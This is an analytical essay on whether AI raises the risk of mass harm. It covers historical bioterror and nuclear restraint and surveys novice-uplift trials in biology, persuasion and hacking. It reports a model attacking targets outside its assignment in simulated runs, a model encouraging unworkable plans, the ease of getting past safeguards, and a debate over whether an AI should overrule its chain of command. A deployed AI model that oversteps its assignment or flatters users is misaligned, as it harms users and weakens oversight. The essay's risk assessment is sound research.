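Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, had more resources than most private groups. Donations and businesses had made it rich, and its thousands of members included trained scientists, for whom it built laboratories. The cult expected the end of the world and was willing to hasten it. In *Aum Shinrikyo's biological weapons efforts*, Bleek says its biological weapons programme is the most extensive discovered so far in any non-state group.

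In the early 1990s the cult Aum Shinrikyo tried several times to spread disease or toxins in and around Tokyo. It apparently made no one ill, but the failures did not discourage it. Danzig, Sageman and colleagues studied the cult's biological weapons programme in *Aum Shinrikyo* (2012), with the help of former insiders, some of them on death row. At the launch of the study's first edition, Richard Danzig, a former US navy secretary, said that growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel", while someone with the right training can make a chemical weapon by following a recipe (CNAS, *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat*, 2011). The cult's experience fits that distinction, since it did make the nerve agent sarin.

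The Aum Shinrikyo cult killed eight people with sarin in the city of Matsumoto in 1994, and the police at first suspected an innocent local man. On 20 March 1995 the cult attacked the Tokyo subway, killing 14 people and severely injuring about 50. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* suggests that the original plan for the attack could have killed hundreds of people, perhaps thousands. David Manheim, who founded a research group on extreme risks, told Transformer that the cult had not worked out where and how to release the gas.

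The cult also made the sarin for its attack in a hurry. It had destroyed much of its supply after a newspaper reported in January 1995 that traces of sarin had been found near one of its compounds. In March it expected a police raid and made a new, impure batch. Scrutiny probably reduced the number of deaths, although it may also have prompted the cult to attack when it did. Earlier scrutiny would have been better, but the police had been reluctant to investigate a legally recognised religion.

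### The anthrax letters of 2001

In the weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to American journalists and two senators. Twenty-two people developed anthrax and five of them died. The FBI spent 600,000 hours on the case and interviewed more than 10,000 witnesses. In 2010 the Department of Justice closed the case, concluding that Bruce Ivins, an anthrax researcher at an army laboratory, had acted alone. Ivins had killed himself in 2008, so the evidence against him was never tested at trial. The government had earlier spent years investigating another scientist, Steven Hatfill, and paid him millions of dollars to settle a lawsuit.

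The FBI asked the National Research Council, an independent American scientific body, to review its laboratory work. The reviewers concluded in 2011 that the science alone could not establish where the spores came from. Genetic tests were consistent with the spores having descended from a flask at Ivins's laboratory, but the link was weaker than the Department of Justice had claimed. Some of the matching mutations might have arisen independently, and the FBI had not examined that possibility rigorously. The reviewers did not assess the rest of the evidence, such as Ivins's behaviour and working hours, and took no position on his guilt.

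These doubts limit what the case can show about future attackers. If Ivins did it, the attacker was an insider who already had expert knowledge and a government laboratory, so AI would have added little. If somebody else did it, nobody knows how skilled that person was, and the National Research Council could not judge this from the spores. Amodei's use of Ivins as an example of a skilled person with a motive to kill is therefore reasonable but uncertain.

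The post widened the attack by carrying anthrax spores to people the sender had never met, including workers who handled the mail. The sender stopped after a few letters, for unknown reasons. Doctors treated many exposed people with antibiotics. Anthrax does not normally spread from person to person, so each victim had to come into contact with the spores.

### Why is there so little terrorism?

Aum Shinrikyo and the anthrax letters are famous partly because attacks like them are very rare. Manheim, quoted in Transformer, says people should start by asking why there is so little terrorism. He answers that most people don't want to commit it and that few people have both the motive and the skill, which Amodei also suspects. American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates in biology and medicine every year, but the anthrax letters are still the deadliest biological attack in modern US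 history.

Some researchers give the police more of the credit for the rarity of terrorism outside war zones. *Terrorism and Bathtubs*, an article that compares terrorism with everyday dangers, rejects this explanation and concludes that terrorism is rare in those places largely because few terrorists live there. If that is right, the world can rely on few people wanting to carry out attacks, but if policing explains more of the rarity, the police will have to improve as fast as the means of attack.

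Suppose 100 people in a country want to kill as many strangers as they can, and one person in 10,000 has the skill to do it. If motive and skill are unrelated, the expected number of people with both is 0.01. If AI gives the skill to one person in 100, the expected number rises to 1. These figures are invented, but they show why the small number of biologists who want to kill is only limited reassurance if AI gives the skill to many other people.

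People who are able and willing to do harm can still fail, as Aum Shinrikyo did for years. Attacks on the scale that worries Amodei would require even more to go right. The Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Determining the True Extent of Terrorism's Existential Threat* argues that terrorists could threaten humanity as a whole only if several rare conditions coincided. There are only two known non-state attempts to make biological weapons and spread them through the air, so nobody can calculate from history how rare that would be.

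### Which limits would AI remove?

We can only infer what AI would have changed in these cases. The safest inference is that lack of skill would have been less of an obstacle. The patient coaching that Amodei imagines could have helped Aum Shinrikyo diagnose its failures. Some of the experts Transformer interviewed worry more about help with planning and logistics than about help in the laboratory. But Danzig's point about hands-on experience is a reason for doubt, since a written answer may not give a person practical skill.

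AI might change how many people act on a motive to kill, even if it doesn't directly give anyone that motive. Manheim says that most people are too busy for terrorism. An attack that takes years of work appeals only to the most determined people, but those who are briefly furious might also be drawn to one that took a weekend. None of the cases here tests this, because none of the attackers had an easy way to kill many people.

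The need for many helpers limited states less than one might expect, because most helpers complied. Chinese officials seized the grain, Soviet scientists developed the weapons and FBI agents posted the letters. Obedient AI in their place would therefore have prevented few refusals, though nobody knows how many worse orders leaders never gave because they expected their staff to resist. Helpers limited states more by being able to reveal what they were doing. Pasechnik could tell the British about Biopreparat because the programme could not run without people like him. A government that could run such a programme with 50 trusted people and many AI systems would be much less likely to have a defector.

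The need for labour also limited how many people the FBI could watch. The Church Committee found that, in a sample of the FBI's domestic intelligence cases, 83% involved informants and only 5% involved electronic surveillance. Informants need pay and supervision, and each can follow only a few people. AI that read messages and listened to calls could follow almost everyone at far lower cost. It might also make the FBI's investigations more accurate, and so spare some innocent people. But better information would not have stopped the agency from pursuing King and the students, because it pursued them out of dislike for their influence and opinions.

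Better information could have helped more in China, if the leadership had wanted it. An AI with satellite images could have estimated the harvest without relying on frightened officials, and adjusted the quotas before the villages ran out of food. If Meng and colleagues are right about the rigid quotas, this could have prevented a large share of the deaths. But when Peng, the defence minister, told Mao that the campaign was failing, Mao dismissed him, and he could have switched off an AI more easily.

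Elections, courts and a free press would still limit the harm a government can do, as long as the people who run them remain independent of it. AI could make these institutions more effective. The Church Committee could not establish how far COINTELPRO had continued after 1971, because that would have meant searching more than 500,000 case files. An AI might now do that in days, but investigators would still need the legal power to obtain the files.

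## History: when great power was not abused, and what the record can show

Several governments and armies have held enormous power and used much less of it than they could have. In August 1945 the United States dropped atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki, killing well over 100,000 people. It was the only country with atomic bombs for the next four years, but it did not use them again or try to conquer its rivals.

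### The American nuclear monopoly

One explanation is that President Truman found the bomb abhorrent. The historian Wellerstein (2025) draws partly on the diary of David Lilienthal, who chaired the civilian commission that had custody of the bombs. On 21 July 1948, a few weeks after the Soviet Union began blockading West Berlin, the defence secretary, James Forrestal, asked Truman to hand the bombs over to the military. Truman answered that the bomb "isn't a military weapon", because it wipes out women, children and unarmed people. Two days later he told his cabinet that he had refused the request.

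Lilienthal opposed Forrestal's request, so his diary is not a neutral record, but Truman's decision fits what Lilienthal wrote about him. Truman's reluctance also had limits. That September he tacitly approved a policy under which the military would plan for atomic war and the president would decide whether to use atomic weapons. He assured military leaders that he would give the order if he had to.

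A less flattering explanation for American restraint is that the arsenal was too small to subdue the Soviet Union. *The Soviet Union versus the United States*, a book chapter on the nuclear monopoly, lists 2 American warheads in 1945, 9 in 1946, 13 in 1947, 50 in 1948 and 170 in 1949. In mid-1948 the assembly teams could prepare only two bombs a day, so 50 would have taken 25 days. When General Curtis LeMay ordered a practice attack later that year, half the simulated bombs landed more than three kilometres from the target. The Soviet army had about 175 divisions, and American officials thought it could overrun continental Europe in six months or less. They expected to retreat and then bomb Soviet industry slowly, and they did not think bombing alone would win the war.

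A shortage of atomic bombs would have limited what the United States could achieve in a war, but it did not restrain everyone who planned for one. *The Early War Plans*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports that planners working on one early plan assumed they would have a large number of bombs when the country had nine.

Politics also discouraged an attack. Gentile writes that the idea of attacking the Soviet Union before it could strike became widespread after the war, but leaders were often cryptic about it because Americans believed in never striking first. The National Security Council's *NSC-68* (1950), a statement of American strategy, said that practical and ideological considerations both favoured "means short of war". The United States could also benefit from the bomb without dropping it. Soviet leaders avoided escalating the Berlin crisis partly because they feared nuclear war,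 according to *The Soviet Union versus the United States*, though little direct evidence survives of how they made those decisions.

The Korean War helps separate these explanations. By June 1950 the United States had nearly 300 atomic bombs and over 260 aircraft that could deliver them. The Soviet Union had tested its first bomb the year before and could barely reach American cities. The United States still fought for three years without using any of its bombs, so a small stockpile can't be the whole explanation. But the early restraint depended heavily on the judgement of one president, who resisted the unanimous advice of his military chiefs about who should hold the bombs.

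### Why has nobody used a nuclear weapon since?

No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. The usual explanation is deterrence, meaning that each side holds back because it fears retaliation. Tannenwald (1999), in *The Nuclear Taboo*, calls this explanation "either wrong or incomplete". For example, the United States did not use nuclear weapons against North Vietnam, which had none to retaliate with. A defender of deterrence can answer that North Vietnam's Soviet and Chinese allies had them.

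Tannenwald's alternative explanation is a taboo, a strong shared belief that using nuclear weapons is unacceptable. In *Stigmatizing the Bomb* (2005), she points out that some American officials once thought it plausible to use small nuclear weapons on a battlefield, but that this later became practically unthinkable. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists, she credits the change to antinuclear movements, countries without nuclear weapons, and the eventual stalemate between the superpowers. Fear of retaliation therefore helped create the taboo, so evidence for one explanation isn't always evidence against the other. Tannenwald also accepts that luck played a part.

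The nuclear taboo was too new to explain much of the restraint of 1945–49, and it took hold after the world had seen what the bomb did to Hiroshima and Nagasaki. If restraint in the use of AI had to develop in the same way, it might come too late for the transition period. Rendall argues that even nuclear deterrence can't last indefinitely, and that people tolerate it because most of the expected harm will fall on future generations.

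### South Africa's bombs and Moscow's soldiers

South Africa is the only country to have built its own nuclear weapons and then given them up. It had made six when President F. W. de Klerk, who took office in 1989, ordered them destroyed. In 1991 it joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and international inspectors later checked its records of how much enriched uranium it had produced. De Klerk revealed the programme to parliament in 1993.

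De Klerk said that South Africa no longer needed its nuclear bombs because the Cold War was ending and Cuban troops were leaving nearby Angola. Critics suspect that the white government did not want a black majority government to inherit them. The white government was not restrained in general, since it had enforced apartheid and run a secret chemical and biological programme that produced poisons for assassinations. The case shows that a state can give up a terrible weapon, but it is little evidence of what rulers would do if keeping the weapon still served their interests.

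In Moscow in August 1991, it was soldiers and security officers, rather than leaders, who held back. Hardline Soviet officials confined Mikhail Gorbachev to his holiday home, sent tanks into the capital and planned an assault on the Russian parliament building, where Boris Yeltsin was leading the resistance. Tens of thousands of people had gathered outside. Officers of Alpha, a KGB special unit assigned to the assault, decided not to attack, and several army commanders also stalled. Three men died in a clash with armoured vehicles nearby, but there was no massacre. The defence minister withdrew the troops the next day, and the coup collapsed.

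Two years later President Yeltsin, in conflict with the parliament, ordered tanks to shell the same building, and after some hesitation the army obeyed. The official death toll for the conflict was nearly 150. Soldiers' willingness to refuse orders had saved many lives in 1991, but nobody could have counted on it, because it evidently depended on who gave the order and who seemed likely to win.

### How flying became safe

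Many people died in airline accidents before airlines learned how to make such deaths rare. After two Comet jets broke up in the air in 1954, British investigators put a Comet fuselage in a tank and repeatedly pumped water in and out of the cabin to imitate pressure changes in flight. The metal eventually cracked, which revealed a weakness that designers had not understood. In 1977 two jumbo jets collided on a runway in Tenerife and 583 people died. One captain had begun his take-off without clearance, and his crew had not challenged him forcefully enough. Airlines later trained junior crew to raise concerns and captains to listen to them.

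This worked because a crash is hard to hide and leaves wreckage and recordings, which investigators have the power to examine. Airlines and manufacturers also had decades to apply the lessons. Even so, two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after flight-control software acted on false readings from a single sensor. Boeing had left the software out of the pilots' manual. Airlines kept flying the model for more than four months after the first crash.

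Safety is also easier to measure in aviation than in AI, because a flight either lands safely or doesn't. *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* points out that AI can go wrong in as many ways as human intelligence can. A benefits office might not find out for years that its AI had been making mistakes, because the people it wrongly refused would be scattered and might blame themselves.

### What a clean record can prove

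Historians tend to study disasters, and people arguing the other side can pick famous cases of restraint, so neither set of cases is a fair sample of how people use great power. A count of successful coups, for example, leaves out the officers who could have staged one but never thought of it, so it doesn't show how often people with that power abuse it.

Survivorship can also distort the record. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) argues that people underestimate how often disasters happen if those disasters would have left nobody to study them. For example, if 1,000 inhabited planets each had a 50% chance of a huge volcanic eruption, and inhabitants had a 10% chance of surviving one, about 500 planets would have no eruption and about 50 of the others would still have inhabitants. Only one in eleven of these 550 planets would show traces of an eruption, though the true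 chance was 5.5 times as high. If nobody could survive an eruption, every planet that still had inhabitants would show no traces of eruptions, and the paper concludes that such a record deserves no confidence.

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, replies that this overlooks the evidence that survival provides. Ćirković and colleagues start with a known risk and work out what survivors would see, but real people have to estimate an unknown risk from what they see. Suppose half of the 1,000 planets are completely safe and the other half are so dangerous that four in five lose all their inhabitants. Survivors remain on 500 safe planets and 100 dangerous ones. All 600 planets have clean records, but five out of six are safe, compared with half of the original 1,000, so a clean record is still evidence of safety.

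Thomas also imagines a Martian who would have existed whatever happened on Earth. If she learned that Earth had gone a very long time without a fatal eruption, she would reasonably conclude that such eruptions are rare. Thomas thinks people on Earth should conclude the same, because they have the same evidence about volcanoes. He admits that a full answer depends on disputed questions about how people should reason from their own existence.

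His reply seems convincing, but the dispute has little bearing on nuclear weapons. Most nuclear wars would probably leave survivors who could record them. If nine in ten did, and the chance of war had been 50%, the formula that Ćirković and colleagues use gives a true risk only about 6% higher than the apparent one. They wrote mainly about natural disasters, for which the record covers millions of years.

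A bigger problem is that the nuclear record covers only 81 years. If the chance of nuclear use had been 5% every year, the chance of getting this far without it would have been less than 2%. At 1% a year it would have been 44%, and at 0.1% it would have been 92%. The record is therefore strong evidence against a yearly risk of 5%, but it does little to show whether the risk is 1% or 0.1%. The difference matters because a 1% yearly risk would make nuclear use more likely than not within the next 70 years. Near misses could help narrow the range, but only if someone can judge how close each came to war.

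### Which past cases resemble AI?

A reference class is the group of past cases used to estimate what will happen in a new one, and the choice of class can decide the answer. Nuclear weapons have not been used in war in the 81 years since 1945. A simple rule devised by the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace therefore puts the chance of their use at 1 in 83 for the next year and about 11% for the next ten. Including 1945 roughly doubles the estimate for the next year. The record is worse still if the class is countries that alone possessed a decisive new weapon, since the United States dropped an atomic bomb on a city three weeks after its first test.

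AI in the transition period would be new, so the early decades of flying are a fairer comparison than commercial aviation today. The death rate was far higher in those decades, so using today's accident rate leads to a much more hopeful answer.

Someone who compares advanced AI to automated government will think of Horizon and Robodebt, and expect officials to ignore complaints for years. These cases are also a biased sample, because they are famous for failing. Many governments have used computers to pay pensions and collect taxes for decades without a comparable scandal, but nobody seems to have counted how many.

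Each class is useful for assessing a different part of the claim about human direction. Nuclear weapons are the best guide to what rulers do with the means to kill millions. Automated government shows how ordinary mistakes can persist when the victims have little power, and aviation shows how quickly an industry can learn if its failures are public. These classes are all weak evidence about a technology that millions of private people can use, because hardly any private person has had access to a nuclear weapon or a government database.

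### Where the comparisons break down

AI is easier to copy than any of these technologies. South Africa could melt down its bombs, and inspectors could compare the uranium with production records. A government that claimed to have deleted a dangerous AI model could still have a copy on a drive, and even if it had kept none, it would have no way to prove that.

AI may also leave less time to object and fewer people able to do so. Truman could take two days over Forrestal's request, and even a president who wanted a nuclear war would have had to wait for the bombs. The plotters in Moscow needed Alpha's officers to agree, but they would not have needed agreement from obedient machines. AI also has far more uses than a bomb. A taboo against any use of nuclear weapons has a clear boundary, but a ministry might use the same AI to pay benefits and to search for dissidents.

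Other differences are encouraging. A company that runs its own AI can correct every copy it controls at once, whereas an airline has to train thousands of pilots after an accident. AI could watch for signs of misuse and warn people in time to act. It might even deter some attackers by helping them predict the results. *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* argues that Pearl Harbor and 9/11 mostly failed to advance their planners' aims, and that better calculation might have prevented the attacks.

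According to the same essay, how much harm a hostile power can do depends on how strong it is compared with everyone else. With its present weapons, North Korea might have ruled the world 200 years ago, but today it is poor and isolated. If many people have powerful AI and most of them use it for defence, they may be able to contain one malicious user. But power isn't always spread so evenly, as the American monopoly showed, and someone with a long lead in AI might not face an equal for years.

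An AI could also be built to refuse a terrible order, as Alpha's officers did, or to doubt a false alarm, as Petrov did. *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* recommends against letting AI overrule its chain of command on moral grounds, and acknowledges that this rules out an AI that would act as Petrov did. The essay would prefer that AI follow the rules and humans decide when to break them. That makes AI more predictable, but it leaves refusal to people, and fewer people may be in a position to refuse.

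## Experiments: does AI help people do dangerous things?

Researchers can test whether AI helps people do dangerous things by setting volunteers a safe task, giving AI to only some of them, and comparing the results. The task has to substitute for a real attack, because nobody can repeat Aum Shinrikyo's failed attacks with AI to see whether they would have succeeded. Most of these experiments concern biology, where Amodei fears that AI will give people who want to kill the skill they usually lack.

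### How an uplift trial works

An uplift trial compares people who attempt a task with an AI model's help to a control group that attempts the same task with only the internet. The control group is needed because some people would succeed without the model. Researchers assign people to the groups at random, so that only chance can give one group more talented or determined members. If 30 of 100 people with no training complete a laboratory task with the model's help, and 28 of 100 complete it using only a search engine and some videos, the estimated uplift is small.

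Before the experiment starts, researchers should also name the primary endpoint, which is the outcome that will decide the question. Otherwise they could measure twenty things and report whichever one suits their theory. The people who judge the results should not know which participants used AI.

Experiments have to use a harmless stand-in for the dangerous task, such as producing a virus that doesn't cause disease. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, published experiments therefore have not yet shown whether AI can help people make real pathogens, which may need different handling. Making parts of a weapon to find out would probably violate the treaty that bans biological weapons.

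Trials are also slow. According to a post by one of its authors for METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI, the largest laboratory trial so far cost $1.9 million and occupied four people for more than a year. AI companies released four new leading models while it was running. Companies typically have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release, so they rely heavily on benchmarks, fixed sets of questions or tasks that they can give to each new model.

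### The Virology Capabilities Test

The Virology Capabilities Test is a widely used benchmark in this field, developed by SecureBio, a non-profit that works on preventing pandemics. Its 322 questions concern practical problems in virus experiments and leave out explicitly hazardous material. Each question comes with a list of statements, and an answer counts as correct only if it selects every true statement and no false ones. A list of five statements allows 32 selections, so a random guess would be right about 3% of the time.

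About three dozen leading virologists averaged 22% on portions of the test, while the newest models scored between 55% and 61% by May 2026, according to Hindustan Times. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports that Beam scored 52% on the questions without images, level with DeepSeek V4 Pro. DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, so people can now use a model with this kind of knowledge without a company being able to monitor them.

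Until early 2025, benchmarks like this one were somewhat reassuring, because models knew less than experts and so seemed unlikely to replace them. Then OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of the experts on questions from their own specialities. But a high score doesn't prove that a model is dangerous, because a person still has to ask it the right question, recognise a wrong answer and do the physical work.

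Benchmarks also become less useful as models improve. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* that many biology tasks are no longer informative. Models have recently improved mainly on the difficult tasks that researchers think matter most for real risks.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether people with little experience could do the physical work. In the summer of 2025 they recruited 153 people from the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, about half of them from biological subjects. They assigned 76 to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The models ran without the filters that normally block answers about dangerous biology.

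All participants had four hours of training in using AI before the researchers assigned them to groups. They then worked in a real laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions. Nobody taught them how to do the experiments, and they had to pick their materials from a list that included things they didn't need. They could attempt each task as often as they liked.

The primary endpoint was completing all three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

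These numbers are too small to support a firm conclusion. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are compatible with anything from a cut of about three-quarters in the success rate to more than a doubling. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without, but the tasks turned out to be much harder. At the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have meant nine or ten successes with AI instead of about five. The trial is good evidence that the AI of mid-2025 did not turn most novices into competent virologists, but it does little to show that AI made no difference.

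Other results suggest that AI helped a little. The AI group did better at four of the five tasks in the trial and at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. The clearest difference among the tasks was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without, though chance could plausibly explain that gap. The difference was statistically significant among people who attended nearly every session, but one such result is not surprising when researchers test several tasks in more than one way.

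Hong and colleagues then pooled all five tasks in a statistical model, so that results on each task could inform the estimates for the others. They estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by 1.42, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If 20 out of 100 novices would succeed without AI, the best estimate is that 28 would succeed with it, but it could be anywhere from 15 to 52. The researchers had not planned this analysis in advance, so it deserves less weight than the primary endpoint.

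The people who used AI most were no better at growing cells than those who used it least. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource. Over the weeks, people with AI came to see it as less helpful, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

This trial comes close to the scenario in which an AI coaches an unskilled person for weeks. With the models of mid-2025, the coaching mostly failed. A real attacker might work for longer than eight weeks, and might also study at home, which the participants had agreed not to do. But an attacker would have to set up a laboratory and obtain materials, which the participants had from the start.

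### Novices at a computer

Zhang, Knight and colleagues published a much more worrying result the same month in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026). They gave novices eight sets of biology problems to solve on a computer. Ten people from subjects such as English and philosophy answered written questions over two months, sometimes with AI and sometimes with only the internet. Another 47 people, who had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program, mostly worked on one longer task each, with up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

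AI raised the novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times the control group's accuracy, but the interval they give, from 2.63 to 6.87, is for an odds ratio. Odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. At 5% accuracy, the odds are 5 ÷ 95, or about 0.053. Multiplying that by 4.16 gives 0.219, which corresponds to 18% accuracy. So 4.16 seems to be the odds ratio, while accuracy with AI was about three and a half times the control group's, which is still a large effect.

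On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 27.7% with AI and 5.1% without. Experts had scored 22.2%. Novices with AI also beat experts on two of the three other problem sets that had expert scores. The experts had no AI and only 15 to 30 minutes for each question. The results suggest that, on many such questions, access to AI helps more than years of training, but they don't show how well experts would do with AI.

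Zhang and colleagues randomised only the people who did the longer tasks, although *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), an article about the two studies, calls both randomised trials. The ten people who answered written questions alternated between working with and without AI in a fixed order. Most people on the written tasks were also paid by the hour, with no bonus for correct answers, which gave them little reason to cheat but also little reason to keep trying when they had no AI. These weaknesses may have exaggerated the gap, but probably don't explain all of it.

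AI did not help on one of the eight problem sets, a long virology exercise in which people with AI scored 53.4% and people without it scored 58.2%. Everyone doing this exercise was given the main scientific paper on the subject. Zhang and colleagues suspect this removed much of AI's advantage, which may come from finding the right source. They also accidentally left out part of the instructions, so the result is hard to interpret.

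### Why models did better without people

The models often scored higher on their own than novices did when using them. On one molecular biology test, models alone scored 49.2%, while novices with AI scored 25.3%.

Adding a person may have made the answers worse because 83% of the people with AI tried to check its answers rather than simply copying them. About half expressed uncertainty when they compared different models. Checking works well when the checker knows more than the AI, but a novice who sees two plausible answers may have no way to choose between them and may reject the correct one. Zhang and colleagues found that people who deferred more to the models tended to score higher.

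The main exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions from many fields. Novices with AI scored 27.8% on it, and the best model alone scored 21.1%. But a few participants had found the questions online, so this is weak evidence that people improve on what AI can do alone.

Zhang and colleagues also report that 89.6% of the people with AI gave no sign of difficulty in getting past the models' safeguards, and conclude that safeguards hardly hinder dangerous use. That conclusion is too strong, because a person who doesn't complain about refusals may not have asked for anything the model would refuse. The Virology Capabilities Test, for example, avoids openly hazardous topics. They add that a plausible but false answer may deter an attacker better than a refusal, because a refusal only prompts the attacker to look elsewhere. But such answers would also mislead any honest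 scientist whose question looked suspicious.

### Practical skill or bad advice?

Both studies relied largely on models from the first half of 2025, so the age of the models can't explain why AI helped so much more at a computer than in the laboratory. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the evidence, suggests that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for physical work. One explanation is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, skills that people learn by practice and can't easily put into words. This fits Danzig's point about hands-on experience, and it would explain why so many participants turned to videos.

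But the details of the laboratory trial don't fit this explanation very well. Growing cells was supposed to require a lot of tacit knowledge, but more than half of the control group learned to do it without AI or a teacher. People with AI had much more trouble assembling DNA, a task that begins with analysis on a computer.

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models to find out what had gone wrong in that task. Only 29 people in the AI group had used materials and a method that could have worked, and 12 of them (41%) succeeded. The original analysis had counted 56 people who requested the correct materials, which made it look as if most of them had failed at the physical work. But many of the 56 had also requested the wrong materials, and then used those.

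If all 60 people who requested materials had received and followed good advice, and 41% of them had succeeded, about 25 would have finished instead of 12. That is probably too optimistic, because the people who followed bad advice may also have been less careful in the laboratory and some might have failed anyway. Still, the reanalysis shows that part of the problem was the advice, which is likely to improve faster than people's practical skills. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes, and that the older models did much worse with badly worded questions.

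Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that society should not depend on would-be attackers being bad at laboratory work, because the simplest forms of biological misuse require only basic skills. They work for SecureBio, which also created the Virology Capabilities Test and contributed to both the computer study and the reanalysis, so much of the more worrying evidence comes from one organisation. The laboratory trial, by contrast, received some of its funding from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by AI companies. The Forum also had a representative on the trial's advisory board, but the funders had no authority over how the researchers ran the trial.

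### What about newer models?

No one appears to have published a laboratory trial of novices using models from 2026. Active Site, the non-profit that ran the first such trial with novices, planned to finish a follow-up by the end of the year. Joe Torres, one of its researchers, told Hindustan Times that newer models seemed less likely to invent plausible but wrong DNA sequences. The result will also matter to forecasters. Some have said how much a larger uplift would raise their estimates of the risk of a human-caused outbreak, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*.

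Until then, most of the evidence about newer models comes from the companies that sell them. In 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all strengthened their safeguards as a precaution, because they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific training develop biological weapons. Models had begun to outperform experts on benchmarks, which removed one reason to think they were safe, but the companies had not shown that a novice could succeed.

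The companies set thresholds, levels of capability that call for stricter protection. Anthropic wrote in its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, a report on the model's abilities and risks, that without safeguards the model "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". But it judged that Mythos 5 had not reached the threshold for helping people create new kinds of chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic set that threshold, judged whether the model had reached it, and earns money from the model, so outsiders have reason to want independent tests. Its admission that the model could help well-resourced attackers is more credible because it was not in the company's commercial interest.

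OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* describes a benchmark of 100 routine laboratory tasks in which an AI has to interpret raw experimental data, including ambiguous images and failed experiments. These tasks are closer to real work than a written exam is. But the benchmark tests AI systems by themselves, so it can't show whether a novice would carry out their advice correctly.

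In November 2026 the United Kingdom was setting up a laboratory, partly to make sure that AI doesn't help anyone build a biological weapon. According to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*, the government will provide £100 million, and OpenAI and Anthropic have committed up to £200 million. The money could pay for many trials on the scale of Active Site's, though the laboratory will also work on new medicines and vaccines.

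### Experts may gain more than novices

Some researchers think that novices are the wrong people to study. Aum Shinrikyo's members included trained scientists, so an experiment with undergraduates is weak evidence of how much AI would have helped the cult. Experts can ask more precise questions and are more likely to notice bad answers. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who has interviewed people from Cold War weapons programmes, points out that people who need a model's help can't tell when its advice is wrong.

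*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that even basic university training in biology may let people benefit more from AI than novices do. Hong and colleagues found no clear sign of this when they compared participants with more and less experience. But none of their participants had much experience, and they could make the comparison for only one task.

Hindustan Times reports that in Anthropic's own tests, biologists with doctorates worked much faster with the company's Mythos and Opus models than with only the internet, and wrote better plans for complex virus experiments. Yet every plan contained errors serious enough to make the experiment fail. One evaluator wrote that some of the steps Mythos suggested "would actually guarantee failure". Experts who proposed unworkable ideas often received encouraging responses from the model.

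These findings offer some reassurance, but a skilled team could try a plan that failed in a test, work out what went wrong and ask the AI again. Testing this properly would require a long trial with experts in a real laboratory. METR's post explains that this is difficult because experts are hard to recruit, researchers have no agreed way to score original work, and the study itself could produce dangerous knowledge. The post recommends that companies develop safeguards before trials show an urgent need for them, because good filters can take months to build.

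Both kinds of study also leave out much of what an attack requires. According to Transformer, most tests measure how well models can guide people through designing and producing a pathogen. Jasper Götting, a researcher at SecureBio, told its reporter that the operational side of developing a weapon is a little less well understood. The participants also used chatbots rather than biological design tools, specialised AI systems that can predict the structure of proteins or design new ones. These tools are hard for a beginner to use. A journalist writing for Transformer, who has a doctorate in neuroscience, searched a database of protein structures and understood little of the results. But researchers expect chatbots to start operating such tools for users within a few years, which would remove much of the difficulty.

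### Persuasion and hacking

Persuading people doesn't require a laboratory, so AI can do more of the task through words alone. In *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* (June 2026), Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. Unlike the biology trials, this study compared AI with skilled people instead of measuring how much it improves an unskilled person's performance. But the practical implication is similar, because a fraudster or propagandist who could never have hired a team of expert persuaders might now get the same service from AI.

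It is less clear how far the result extends. Donating to a cause is legal and most people approve of it, so success at fundraising doesn't show that AI could persuade people to support a coup or hurt their neighbours. People might also become more suspicious as they learn how persuasive AI can be.

AI can also do much of the work of hacking by itself. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, examined an early version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off. The Next Web reported in September 2026 that in 29.2% of simulated runs, the model completed an attack on targets outside its assignment by going through software that other organisations rely on (a supply-chain attack). OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did the same in 6.3% of runs.

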